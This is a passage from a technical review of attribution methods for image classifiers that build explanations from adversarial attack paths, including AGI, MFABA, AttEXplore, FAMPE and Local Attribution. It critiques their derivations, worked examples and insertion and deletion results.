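That last step does not hold in general. Suppose a network has two pixels and two hidden values, $h = (2x_1, x_2)$, and the rival's score is the sum of the hidden values, so $w_k = (1, 1)$. Steepest ascent in the hidden layer raises both hidden values equally. The gradient with respect to the pixels is $(2, 1)$, and a step in that direction changes the hidden values in a 4 to 1 ratio. To raise them equally, the pixels would have to move in the direction $(0.5, 1)$. If $J$ is the matrix of slopes of the hidden values with respect to the pixels, backpropagation multiplies $w_k$ by the transpose of $J$, but the argument requires multiplying by something that acts like the inverse of $J$. In a ReLU network, $J$ also changes from one linear region to the next, so the path through the hidden layer generally bends wherever the input enters a new region.

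AGI departs further from the argument by using only the sign of each gradient entry, as PGD does. Pan and colleagues chose signed steps to help the search get past local maxima and cross the decision boundary. In the example, a signed step changes both pixels equally and the hidden values in a 2 to 1 ratio, which is again a different direction.

The two halves of the derivation also conflict, because the gradients of all the classes cancel only for probabilities, while the gradient field in the hidden layer is constant only for class scores. With more than two classes, the direction of $\nabla p_k$ in the hidden layer changes as the probabilities change, so even a search in that layer would generally follow a curve. Steepest descent can run without linearity, which is why Pan and colleagues remark that linearity is not required, but there is then no reason to expect a straight line. A straight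 line along $w_k$ would also not be the shortest route to the boundary. In the hidden layer, the boundary between the two classes is perpendicular to $w_k - w_c$, so the shortest route also lowers the predicted class's score.

Finding a true shortest path requires a different computation from AGI, which fixes only the starting point and never compares paths. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) fix both ends and search over the paths between them, measuring length by how much the model's output changes along the way. For inputs with two features, they connect thousands of sampled points into a network of short links and run a standard shortest-path algorithm. For images, they adjust a whole path at once, which they acknowledge gives only a heuristic approximation.

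*IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) uses distance in the last hidden layer more directly. It changes the input step by step to bring the input's hidden values closer to those of a real picture of another class. Like AGI, it multiplies the gradient of the predicted class by the steps of the search. The steps still come from backpropagation, so the path may not be straight in the hidden layer, but the search does reduce distance there. However, the user has to supply the picture of the other class.

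The path formula accepts any path, so these points don't invalidate AGI's attributions, but the choice of this particular path needs support from experiments.

### The algorithm

AGI takes an input, a step size $\varepsilon$, a number of rival classes to sample and a limit on the number of steps. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the rival classes at random from all classes except the predicted one.
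2. For each rival $k$, start again from the original input with all attributions at zero.
3. Compute the gradient of the rival's output and set the step to $d = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla f_k(x))$.
4. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's output at the same point, multiply it by the step feature by feature, and subtract the product from the attributions.
5. Add the step to the input. Return to step 3 unless the model now predicts class $k$ or the search has reached the step limit.
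6. Add up the attributions for all the sampled rivals.

Step 4 subtracts because the search moves away from the input, whereas the attributions measure the change from the adversarial example back to the input. The search continues until the model predicts the chosen rival class, so it can pass through regions where the model predicts a third class. If it reaches the step limit first, the algorithm keeps the attributions it has accumulated, even though the path did not end in an adversarial example for that rival.

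An example with two features and one rival shows the arithmetic. To keep the numbers simple, it uses class scores:

$$f_c(a, b) = a + b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 0.75), \qquad f_k(a, b) = 2b - a - 1$$

At the input $(1, 1)$, the predicted class scores 2.25 and the rival scores 0. The rival's gradient is $(-1, 2)$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the step is $(-0.5, 0.5)$. Multiplying this step element by element by the predicted class's gradient, $(2, 1)$, and changing the sign gives attributions of $(1, -0.5)$. At the new point, $(0.5, 1.5)$, the scores are 2 and 1.5, so the prediction has not changed. The ReLU is now off, and the predicted class's gradient is $(1, 1)$. The next step is again $(-0.5, 0.5)$ and adds $(0.5, -0.5)$ to the attributions. At $(0, 2)$ the rival's score is higher, at 3 against 2, so the search stops with attributions of $(1.5, -1)$.

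These add up to 0.5, although the predicted class's score differs by only 0.25 between the two ends of the path. The ReLU switched off halfway through the first step, but the algorithm used the old slope for the whole step. Smaller steps would reduce this error.

The sign of the second attribution is a more serious problem. The value $-1$ suggests that the second feature counts against the predicted class, but using the margin in step 4 gives $(2.5, 1)$, with both features in favor. As with BIG's errors on class scores, the cause is that the attributions omit the rival class's response to the features. Pan and colleagues derive their method from probabilities, which avoid this problem when only two classes are likely, so a user should apply the method to probabilities. Users need some care to do this because, as *Why Not Other Classes?* points out, classifiers built with the PyTorch library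 usually output class scores, and popular explanation tools often explain those scores by default.

### The adversarial example is not the closest one

Pan and colleagues object that IG's baseline is vaguely defined. If a baseline should convey no signal, both a black image and white noise qualify, and there is no clear way to choose between them. They argue that an adversarial example is clearly defined because it is the closest changed input that the model assigns to the target class.

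Their algorithm takes steps of a fixed size and stops at the first point where the network predicts the target class. It does not look for the closest such point or try to shorten the distance afterward. In the example above, it stops at $(0, 2)$, about 1.41 from the input, while the nearest boundary point is $(0.2, 1.4)$, about 0.89 away. The experiments used a step size of 0.05 and a limit of 20 steps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step is about 17 times the largest change that Eriksson and colleagues allowed in their gradient experiment, and 20 steps in the same direction would turn a black pixel white. Unlike PGD, the published algorithm does not limit the total change.

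So the end point depends on the step size and the step limit as well as the model. Two years later, members of the same group were more cautious, writing in *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) that AGI still relies on baselines and paths, and that a slightly different starting point could lead to completely different attack paths.

### Sampling the rivals

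Each ImageNet photograph has 999 rival classes, too many to search separately, so Pan and colleagues sample 20. They reason that many contrasts share the same information, since what separates a Labrador from a cat is much the same as what separates a shepherd dog from a cat. With 20 rivals and at most 20 steps each, AGI needs up to 800 gradients. This took about 15 seconds per image for the classifier InceptionV3 on a 2016 graphics card. They estimate it would take less than a second if the searches ran in parallel.

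A random sample of 20 includes any particular rival class only 2% of the time, so it nearly always leaves out the runner-up, which is usually the rival of interest. *Why Not Other Classes?* gives the example of a food classifier, whose users would ask why it did not label an apple pie "bread pudding" but would rarely ask why it did not choose "Greek salad". Pan and colleagues mention that choosing rivals by meaning might work better or require fewer rivals, but they did not try it.

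Summing over many rivals may also erase the contrast. *Why Not Other Classes?* tested a version that subtracts the plain average of all rivals' attributions from the predicted class's attributions. The heatmaps were almost identical to ordinary ones because the rivals' attributions largely canceled out, leaving a small average. Eriksson and colleagues found the same. AGI combines rivals differently, so this result doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that treating all rivals equally mostly preserves what the contrasts have in common.

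Comparing a class with only its strongest rival also has a drawback, because the explanations for the top two classes are then exact opposites and any information about a third is lost. In one photograph from *Why Not Other Classes?*, the model gave "groove-billed ani" a probability of 0.48, "fish crow" 0.25 and "shiny cowbird" 0.18. The bird's head counted toward both the ani and the cowbird, but more toward the cowbird. Weighting each rival by its probability revealed this, while comparing only the ani and the crow could not.

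### Insertion and deletion scores

Pan and colleagues compared AGI with the saliency map and with IG using a black baseline. They averaged insertion and deletion scores over 1,000 ImageNet photographs for two classifiers, InceptionV3 and ResNet152. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method | Insertion, InceptionV3 | Insertion, ResNet152 | Deletion, InceptionV3 | Deletion, ResNet152 |
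|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.294 | 0.262 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Saliency map | 0.537 | 0.407 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 1 rival | 0.408 | 0.405 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| AGI, 5 rivals | 0.503 | 0.475 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| AGI, 10 rivals | 0.532 | 0.489 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 20 rivals | 0.561 | 0.503 | 0.048 | 0.060 |

AGI with 20 rival classes has the highest insertion score on both networks, well above IG. On InceptionV3, however, it beats the saliency map by only 0.024, and with 10 or fewer rival classes it scores below the saliency map. That is a weak result for a method meant to improve on the gradient at a single point, though its lead on ResNet152 is clearer.

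AGI does worse than IG on deletion for both networks. With 20 rivals, its score is one and a half times IG's on InceptionV3 and twice IG's on ResNet152. Pan and colleagues discount this gap because all the deletion scores are very small. They argue that such scores reveal little, since removing a few pixels can itself act as an adversarial change and lower the network's confidence, whether or not those pixels mattered. This is a reasonable ground for ignoring the gap, but it leaves insertion as the only numerical evidence for AGI. The deletion ranking later reversed when Li and colleagues tested 5,000 images and averaged the results for black and blurred replacement pixels, so it evidently depends on the details of the test.

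Increasing the number of rival classes from 1 to 10 raised the insertion score on InceptionV3 by about 0.014 per added class, but going from 10 to 20 raised it by only 0.003 per class. Pan and colleagues conclude that a small sample represents all the rivals. The score would also level off if the details specific to each rival were averaging out, leaving a general map of the object. Deletion scores got slightly worse as rivals were added, which is consistent with this second explanation because a smoother map is less likely to highlight the few pixels whose removal has the largest effect.

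(In their 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues describe AGI as averaging over rivals, whereas the original algorithm sums. Both rank the pixels in the same order, so these scores would not change.)

### Heatmaps and the koala

The rest of the evidence is visual. For a photograph of an Indian elephant in shadow, IG's heatmap left the dark body unmarked, as expected with a black baseline, while AGI's marked it. In general, IG's high values were scattered over the picture, while AGI's were concentrated on the object. All the published heatmaps omit the lowest 80% of values and cap the top 1%, so they show only where each method puts its highest attributions.

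To test whether the curved path contributed to this, Pan and colleagues kept AGI's adversarial examples but added up gradients along a straight line from each one to the input. The heatmaps became scattered again, so Pan and colleagues concluded that an unsuitable path can cause scatter. This is the only direct test of the path, and it provides only example pictures, without insertion or deletion scores for the straight-line version.

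The result also has a simpler explanation than distance in the hidden layer. Signed steps move every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, and each move adds to the attribution along the curve. Attribution along the straight line reflects only each pixel's net change. A pixel that moved up ten times and down ten times gets zero attribution along the straight line, but it can get a large attribution along the curve if the predicted class's gradient changed sign at the same points as the rival's. The curve would then produce a fuller heatmap regardless of its shape in the hidden layer.

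In the koala photograph, AGI highlighted only the animal's body when the rival class was "toilet tissue", but also highlighted part of the tree trunk when the rival was "polecat". Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because koalas live in trees and polecats do not. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the heatmap and did not test it by removing the trunk to see whether the koala's lead over the polecat shrank.

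*Why Not Other Classes?* describes a test of this kind on a picture of a black-footed albatross, to which the model gave a probability of 0.731 for "northern fulmar" and 0.221 for the correct class. The experimenters blurred the pixels that counted against "albatross" according to a heatmap, which should have raised the probability of "albatross". With an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap, that probability fell below 0.05, because most of the bird's features supported both classes and the blurring removed them. With the heatmap weighted by rivals' probabilities, it rose to 0.835. This result also comes from a single picture, but it agrees with the averages that Eriksson and colleagues obtained over many birds.

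Eriksson and colleagues repeated that work and closely matched its numerical results, but they could not reproduce the appearance of its heatmaps. Their heatmaps had much larger negative areas, presumably because the original paper did not describe how to draw them. The same problem could affect any comparison based on how heatmaps look, including the koala example and the test of the straight path.

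### Two randomization checks

A heatmap that outlines the object may look convincing even if the method only detects edges and would draw the same outline for any model. Pan and colleagues therefore ran two checks proposed by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018. One replaced the model's learned parameters with random ones, and the other randomized the labels. An explanation that depends on what the model has learned should change substantially in both cases.

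AGI's heatmaps changed in both checks. The same checks were run on Guided Backpropagation, an older method that passes only non-negative gradients back through the network. Its heatmap stayed nearly the same when the labels were random. The published comparison, a single example, indicates that AGI's heatmaps depend on the model, not just on edges in the image. But a method that turned the model's parameters into meaningless noise would also pass both checks.

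## Exploring many boundaries with stronger perturbations

BIG measures from one boundary point, and AGI measures from one adversarial example for each rival class it samples. In *AttEXplore*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that these points are too narrow a sample of the boundary. They point out that training examples mostly lie far from the boundary, so training does little to determine exactly where it runs. An attack that only just crosses it may have found a local irregularity. They also object that AGI's targeted searches can detour through the regions of other classes.

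Their remedy comes from research on transferable attacks, which use one network to build adversarial examples that also mislead other networks. An example that works on many networks cannot depend on an irregularity in one of them, so the features it changes should matter more reliably. But an attribution should explain one particular network. That network may not have used a feature that most networks use, and an irregularity in its boundary is part of how it classifies. Zhu and colleagues accept that an explanation must concern the model with its current parameters, so they vary the input and keep the parameters fixed.

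### MFABA: every step of one attack

*MFABA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method from the same group, uses a single untargeted attack but collects gradients at every point the attack visits. At each step, the attack computes the gradient $g_j$ of the loss at the current point $x_j$ and moves the input to increase the loss. The "smooth" version takes signed steps, as PGD does. The "sharp" version divides the gradient by its length, so pixels with larger slopes move further. The attack stops when the prediction changes or after 50 steps.

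The derivation starts from a second-order Taylor expansion, which estimates the change in the loss from its slope and its curvature. For a step $\Delta_j = x_{j+1} - x_j$,

$$L(x_{j+1}) - L(x_j) \approx g_j \cdot \Delta_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta_j^{\top} H_j\, \Delta_j$$

The Hessian $H_j$ contains a second derivative for every pair of features, far too many to compute for an image. But the formula only needs the product $H_j \Delta_j$, which is roughly the change in the gradient over the step, $g_{j+1} - g_j$. Substituting this and adding up the steps gives the attribution of feature $i$:

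$$A_i = \sum_j \frac{g_{j,i} + g_{j+1,i}}{2}\,(x_{j+1,i} - x_{j,i})$$

This is the trapezoidal rule, a textbook method for approximating an integral. It multiplies each step by the average of the slopes at its two ends, whereas AGI uses only the slope at the start. In the two-feature example for AGI, this made the attributions add up to 0.5 instead of 0.25. Averaging the first feature's slopes, 2 before the first step and 1 after it, changes its contribution from 1 to 0.75 and makes the total exactly right. (The ReLU happened to switch off exactly halfway through that step. Elsewhere the rule would reduce the error without removing it.)

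Zhu and colleagues found that replacing the first-order sum with the average reduced this error from 0.26 to 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.021 to 0.012 on ImageNet. These figures are presumably distances from 1, because the paper defines the error as the sum of the attributions divided by the true change, which would be 1 for a perfect result.

MFABA therefore computes no second derivatives. It uses the gradients that the attack already computes for each step, plus one at the final point. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), several of whom had also worked on MFABA, nevertheless wrote in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* that its "higher-order derivatives" require more computation. Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) made the same criticism in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*. These derivatives appear in MFABA's derivation, but the algorithm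 does not compute them.

The speed claim has a sound basis, because the attack usually succeeds within 3 to 10 steps, while IG typically needs dozens of gradients or more. On ImageNet with ResNet50, Zhu and colleagues processed 51.6 images per second with MFABA, 6.8 with IG, 0.37 with BIG and 0.28 with AGI. Their abstract's claim that MFABA is more than 101 times faster than earlier methods comes from the comparison with BIG on CIFAR-10. They processed as many images at once as the graphics card could hold, which also favors a method that needs little memory. But in a later comparison in *ABE*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 8.8 images per second for MFABA and 11.9 for IG on the same network. MFABA was also slower than IG on two other convolutional networks but faster on two transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It was still far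 faster than BIG and AGI on all of these networks.

MFABA explains softmax probabilities, which avoids the problem that class scores cause in BSM and BIG. Zhu and colleagues chose probabilities because an attack can raise the predicted class's score even as another class's score overtakes it.

### AttEXplore: random changes to an image's frequencies

MFABA still follows one attack on one network. AttEXplore tries to find a direction that would also work on slightly different networks, which it imitates by changing the image. Zhu and colleagues justify this with a linear model in which changing an input has the same effect as changing a parameter. With weights $(1, 2)$ and input $(3, 4)$, the model outputs 11, and setting either the first input or the first weight to zero lowers the output to 8.

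The method changes frequencies instead of single pixels. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that represent broad areas of light and dark to fine ones that represent edges and texture. For a row of two pixels with values 3 and 1, the coarse pattern is their average, 2, and the fine pattern is the deviation from it, 1. Multiplying the coarse pattern by 1.1 and the fine one by 0.9 gives $2.2 + 0.9 = 3.1$ and $2.2 - 0.9 = 1.3$. AttEXplore adds a little random noise to the pixels, multiplies every frequency by its own random factor with a mean of 1, and transforms the result back:

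$$x_i = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x + \text{noise}) \odot z_i\big)$$

Here $z_i$ contains the random factors, $\odot$ means multiplication element by element, and IDCT is the inverse transform.

The equivalence holds only in part for a real network. Changing the frequencies by fixed factors is a linear operation $M$ on the image, and the first layer multiplies the image by its weights $W$. Since $W(Mx) = (WM)x$, giving the network the altered image produces the same output as giving the original image to a network with first-layer weights $WM$ and the same later layers. The random copies therefore represent close relatives of the explained network rather than independently trained networks. This makes the explanation more likely to remain relevant to the explained network, but weakens the claim that it identifies features many models share.

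At each step, AttEXplore makes 20 altered copies of the current image and averages the gradients of the loss at those copies. It then moves each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its average gradient, multiplies this movement by the average gradient, and adds the product to the pixel's attribution. The experiments used ten steps, or 200 gradients per image. The published formulas include no check that the prediction has changed, which would show that the image had crossed a decision boundary.

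Zhu and colleagues varied the number of steps, which gives some indication of how much the search contributes. These are insertion scores on 1,000 ImageNet photographs (higher is better):

| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.397 | 0.256 | 0.209 |
| AttEXplore, 1 step | 0.424 | 0.347 | 0.265 |
| AttEXplore, 10 steps | 0.464 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| AttEXplore, 30 steps | 0.466 | 0.403 | 0.309 |

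With one step, AttEXplore computes all its gradients at altered copies of the original image, before the search moves away from it. The one-step version achieves about two fifths of the ten-step version's gain over the saliency map on Inception-v3, and more than half on the other two networks. That part of the gain cannot come from following a path across a boundary. Much of it probably comes from averaging gradients over random copies, as SmoothGrad does.

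It is also unclear why frequency changes make attacks more effective. *AttEXplore* cites evidence that networks are more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, but *Frame the adversary* (2026) still treats the mechanism behind frequency-based attacks as an open question.

### AttEXplore++ and ABE

AttEXplore++ replaces the frequency changes with other transferable attacks. Zhu and colleagues tried nine attacks on five networks and reported the better of MIG and GRA for each network. MIG uses integrated gradients to choose its steps, and GRA uses gradients at the current point and at points around it. The average insertion score rose from 0.447 for AttEXplore to 0.491, but deletion scores got worse on all five networks.

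They conclude that more transferable attacks give better attributions, but their results don't always support this. On the transformer MaxViT-T, five of the seven transferable attacks had lower insertion scores than the basic iterative attack, which was not designed to transfer. MIG and GRA may therefore succeed because of how they average gradients, not because of transferability in general.

ABE is a software framework that generalizes the procedure. Each pass of its main loop moves the input, multiplies the movement by the gradient and adds the product to the attributions. The user can choose any rule for the movement. Moving in a straight line from a black image gives IG, and moving the input with an attack gives a method like MFABA. Zhu and colleagues argue that any rule preserves completeness as long as the steps are small. The framework includes 17 attribution methods, which makes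 it easier to compare them under the same conditions.

### FAMPE: separating coarse and fine frequencies

AttEXplore treats all frequencies alike. Yavari and colleagues suspected that this loses fine detail, so they developed the Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer (FAMPE) to weight coarse and fine frequencies separately. They published it in 2025 and revised it substantially in 2026.

FAMPE uses the Fourier transform, which arranges an image's frequencies in a plane with the coarsest at the center. A circle around the center separates the low frequencies from the high ones, and FAMPE calculates its radius for each image. The energy of a frequency is the square of its strength, $|F(u,v)|^2$. The cutoff $c_f$ is the smallest radius that encloses 90% of the total energy, not counting the central point, which represents average brightness:

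$$c_f = \min\Big\{ r : \sum_{0 < \sqrt{u^2+v^2} \le r} |F(u,v)|^2 \ \ge\ 0.9 \sum_{\sqrt{u^2+v^2} > 0} |F(u,v)|^2 \Big\}$$

A photograph of a bird with patterned feathers gets a larger cutoff than one of a smooth object. The boundary between the bands is gradual because FAMPE uses a Gaussian mask.

A single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 then sets the balance. With $M_L$ and $M_H$ as the masks for the low and high frequencies, and $z_i$ and $z'_i$ as random factors with a mean of 1, each altered copy is

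$$x_i = \mathrm{IFFT}\Big(\mathrm{FFT}(x + \text{noise}) \odot \big[\alpha\, M_L \odot z_i + (1-\alpha)\, M_H \odot z'_i\big]\Big)$$

In the formula, $\alpha$ scales the image as well as the noise in each band, although Yavari and colleagues first described it as scaling the noise. In the two-pixel example, $\alpha = 0.8$ reduces the average from 2 to 1.6 and the deviation from 1 to 0.2 before any random change, so the pixels become 1.8 and 1.4 and the network receives a darker, smoother picture. At $\alpha = 1$ the fine detail disappears, and at $\alpha = 0$ mostly edges remain. FAMPE therefore filters the image as well as perturbing it, and Yavari and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 revision that the experiments do not separate the two effects.

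The size of the random factors is uncertain too. *AttEXplore* and the first version of FAMPE give the factors' standard deviation as 16, which would overwhelm the image if applied literally. The revised version of FAMPE gives 16/255, or about 0.06, which typically changes each frequency by a few percent.

The rest of the procedure is the same as in AttEXplore. If $g^t$ is the loss gradient averaged over 20 copies at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the step size, 0.05, then

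$$\Delta x^t = \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g^t), \qquad A = \sum_t \Delta x^t \odot g^t$$

The best balance turned out to depend on the network. Yavari and colleagues tested 11 values of $\alpha$ on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and obtained these average insertion scores:

| Network | Best $\alpha$ | Score at best $\alpha$ | High frequencies only ($\alpha = 0$) | Low frequencies only ($\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
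| MaxViT-T | 0.1 | 0.442 | 0.429 | 0.357 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.4 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.406 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.358 | 0.253 | 0.334 |
| VGG-16 | 0.8 | 0.291 | 0.218 | 0.276 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8 | 0.503 | 0.320 | 0.469 |

MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 are both transformers but fall at opposite ends of the range, so the type of network does not predict the balance. Using both bands was better on average than using either alone. The worst value of $\alpha$ gave a score 19% to 36% lower than the best, which makes $\alpha$ an important choice for a method meant to avoid an arbitrary baseline.

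The best balance also varied between images. No single value was best for more than 26% of the images on any network, and an image's cutoff was almost no help in predicting its best value. FAMPE therefore offers an optional selector. For each of the 11 values, it runs a short version of the method with two steps and five copies, computes a rough insertion score, and then uses the highest-scoring value for the full run. It picked the best value for 26% to 53% of the images, depending on the network, compared with 9% by chance. With the selector, the method requires 2.87 times as much computation as AttEXplore, and because the selector optimizes an insertion score, it can raise that score without improving localization. Yavari and colleagues recommend one fixed value for each network as the default.

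### The loss of sign

A single step shows what the attributions in AttEXplore and FAMPE mean. Suppose the averaged gradient of the loss is $(0.3, -0.1)$ and the step size is 0.05. The attack raises the first feature by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05. Multiplying these movements by the gradient gives contributions of $0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.015$ and $-0.05 \times -0.1 = 0.005$. Both are positive, because the movement always has the same sign as the gradient. In general,

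$$A_i = \eta \sum_t |g_i^t|$$

The method adds up the absolute values of the gradients, so no feature can ever count against the class.

In the example, this hides whether a feature counts for or against the correct class. Raising the first feature increases the loss, so more of it counts against the class, while more of the second counts in favor. With a constant gradient, a baseline of zero and both features equal to 1, applying IG to the loss gives $(0.3, -0.1)$, and the signs distinguish the two features. AttEXplore and FAMPE give both features positive scores, and the score of the feature that counts against the class is three times the other feature's.

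The positive scores are consistent with the path formula. An attack moves every feature in whichever direction harms the class, so each feature's original value is better for the class than its value after the attack. Because the method guarantees this, the user learns nothing about the image from the sign of the scores. The scores measure how sensitive the loss is to each pixel along the attack. They could not be used for a test like the one on the albatross photograph, where the experimenters blurred the pixels that counted against a class.

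Zhu and colleagues derive the same expression in *ABE* and present it as an advantage, because a signed step is optimal when the output is linear. This shows that the step is efficient for an attack, but not that the resulting scores are a good explanation.

Whether a method loses the sign depends on where its step and its gradient come from:

| Method | Gradient that sets the step | Gradient multiplied by the step | Can a step's contribution be negative? |
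|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Rival class, at the current point | Predicted class, at the current point | Yes |
| MFABA | Loss, at the start of the step | Average of the start and end of the step | Only if the slope reverses and becomes steeper |
| AttEXplore and FAMPE | Loss, averaged over altered copies | The same average | No |
| ABE with a plain signed step | Loss, at the current point | The same gradient | No |

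AGI keeps the sign because a feature can raise the scores of both classes or lower both. With only two classes and probabilities as outputs, however, the two gradients are exact opposites, and AGI loses the sign as well. (*AttEXplore* prints a formula for AGI that uses the rival's gradient twice, which would also remove the sign, but the original algorithm does not do this.)

In MFABA, suppose a feature's slope is 0.1 at the start of a step of 0.05 and $-0.3$ at the end. The average slope is $-0.1$, so the feature's contribution is $-0.1 \times 0.05 = -0.005$. The slope changes sign because the loss curves along the path, so the negative contribution doesn't necessarily mean that the feature counted against the class in the original image.

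AttEXplore++ is harder to classify. Its general formula uses the same gradient for the step and the product, but some of its attacks use momentum, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. If the step follows the current gradient and the product uses the one with momentum, their signs can differ. In *AttEXplore*, Zhu and colleagues also mention the option of recomputing the gradient at the current point instead of reusing the average. That would allow negative contributions, but only where the two gradients have opposite signs.

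### What remains of completeness and sensitivity

The first version of FAMPE claimed to satisfy the sensitivity axiom. Yavari and colleagues withdraw this claim in the 2026 revision and state that completeness holds only approximately. The attributions add up to roughly the increase in loss between the start and end of the attack, provided that the steps are small enough for a linear approximation and the gradient averaged over the altered copies is close to the gradient at the actual point on the path.

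The second condition is hard to meet. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the best setting for VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, the copies contain only about a fifth of the original fine detail, and a network may not have similar gradients on such different pictures. The total also describes how much the attack increases the loss, not the lead of the predicted class.

Sensitivity concerns an input and a baseline that differ in exactly one feature. Only that feature changes along a straight line between them, so completeness requires its attribution to equal the whole change in output. An attack changes nearly all features at once, so the attributions can have the correct total even if a particular feature's attribution is zero. Yavari and colleagues therefore conclude that completeness does not establish sensitivity for FAMPE. *MFABA*, *AttEXplore* and *ABE* infer sensitivity from a non-zero total, so the same objection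 applies to their proofs. FAMPE does satisfy implementation invariance if both networks receive the same random numbers and have well-defined gradients at the points it uses.

Even exact completeness would not make these attributions faithful, because dividing the total equally among all pixels would also satisfy it. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Soft Local Completeness* that completeness is not enough for attribution methods in general. They propose encouraging attributions to match the model's response within smaller regions of the image as well, which restricts how a method can distribute the total.

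## Keeping the search close to realistic inputs

Most of the gradients in these methods come from altered images unlike anything in the training data. Training adjusts a network only to its examples, so its behavior elsewhere is partly accidental. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier that separates two clusters of points in a plane. The data determine where the boundary runs between the clusters, but farther out its position depends on accidents such as the network's random starting weights. Setting one feature of every point to zero puts half of the points on the wrong side of this outer part of the boundary, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. That feature then looks essential, although the other one alone is enough to tell the clusters apart.

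An attack is even more likely to end up in such places, because it searches for any small change that alters the prediction. Some researchers conclude that a search should stay where training has made the gradients informative. But the accidental parts of a boundary are still parts of the model, and gradients there correctly describe what the network computes. The objection to using these gradients must therefore be that they may have little to do with how the network handles ordinary inputs.

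### Local Attribution

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*, build a method on this objection. They begin with two questions. Do attributions still mean anything once the features have changed drastically? And once the key features are gone, can anyone still judge the importance of the rest? Their example for the second is a photograph of a cat: after the cat's features disappear, it is hard to say which parts of the background matter more. Nobody knows which features are the key ones until the assessment is over, so the method cannot hold just those fixed. Instead, it keeps every feature close to its original value:

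$$|\tilde{x}_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \frac{x_i}{s}$$

Zhu and colleagues call the inputs within these limits the local space. They set $s$ to 20, so a feature can move by at most 5% of its value. Features with larger values can move further because, they argue, such features are usually less sensitive to change.

Sampling this space evenly would not produce an attribution. If the loss has slope 3, raising a feature by 0.01 adds 0.03 and lowering it by 0.01 subtracts 0.03, so the average change is zero. The method therefore uses attack steps, which always have a preferred direction. Each step takes its direction from the gradient at the previous point but starts again from the original image:

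$$x^{k} = x + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x^{k-1})\big)$$

This keeps every point within half the permitted range, however many steps the search takes.

The method combines untargeted and targeted steps. An untargeted step increases the loss for the predicted class, and each rival influences that loss in proportion to its probability, so unlikely rivals have little effect. A targeted step toward rival $k$ instead weights that rival by $1 - p_k$, which is large for an unlikely class. The method picks rivals in descending order of probability, so unlike AGI it always includes the runner-up. With 20 rivals and 20 steps per search, it needs about 420 gradients per image.

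The formula and the pseudocode differ on the targeted steps. The formula multiplies each step by the gradient of the loss for the original class. The pseudocode uses the loss for the rival class and subtracts the product, which lowers the score of every feature that influences a rival. When a model is confident, its loss for a rival is far more sensitive than its loss for the predicted class, so the pseudocode would rank the most influential pixels last. The method's high insertion scores make that ranking implausible, so the program that produced them presumably doesn't follow the pseudocode.

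### When does an image stop being realistic?

Zhu and colleagues call an intermediate image out-of-distribution if the model no longer gives it the same class as the original. They apply this definition to AGI and MFABA, and argue that after about two attack steps an image has lost what the model needs to recognize the class, so later gradients no longer guide the attribution.

This definition depends on whether an image's label has changed, rather than on whether the image resembles the training data. If the original shows a cat, a real photograph of a dog counts as out-of-distribution even if it comes from the training set, but a patch of noise that the model labels "cat" does not. Because the definition treats every image across a decision boundary as out-of-distribution, it cannot be used as evidence that crossing a boundary harms an explanation.

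The definition also doesn't fit the methods it is meant to criticize. MFABA stops as soon as the prediction changes, so all of its points except the last still have the original class. For IG, Zhu and colleagues give the example of an input $[6, 8, 6, 10]$, whose halfway point to a zero baseline is $[3, 4, 3, 5]$, and say a model would practically never encounter that point. For a photograph, the halfway point is a darker copy. It would probably pass the test, because the correct class's score rose early when Sturmfels and colleagues faded a picture in from black. The objection applies better to AttEXplore, which takes ten steps whether or not the prediction has changed.

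Limiting an attack to two steps doesn't limit how far it can move the input unless the step size is also fixed, since two large steps can cover the same distance as twenty small ones. An adversarial example looks almost identical to the original (a cat in the photograph is still visible, for instance), so comparing it to a photograph whose key features have disappeared is weak.

Local Attribution may use points that its own definition excludes. The boundary points that Wang and colleagues found for a standard ResNet50 were on average about 0.55 from the original image. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 color values, that distance is a change of about 0.0014 in each value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in both experiments, Local Attribution moves a color value of 0.5 by 0.0125 at each step, about nine times as far. Many of its points probably have a different class from the original,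 and the algorithm never checks whether they do.

### Features with no room to move

If a feature's range is proportional to its value, a feature with a value of zero can't change. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.8 and 0, and the gradient of the loss is $(0.3, -5)$. With $s = 20$, an untargeted step moves the first pixel by 0.02 and doesn't move the second, so their contributions are 0.006 and 0. The second pixel gets no attribution although the loss is far more sensitive to it. IG with a black baseline has the same fault, which persists here even though the search no longer uses a black baseline.

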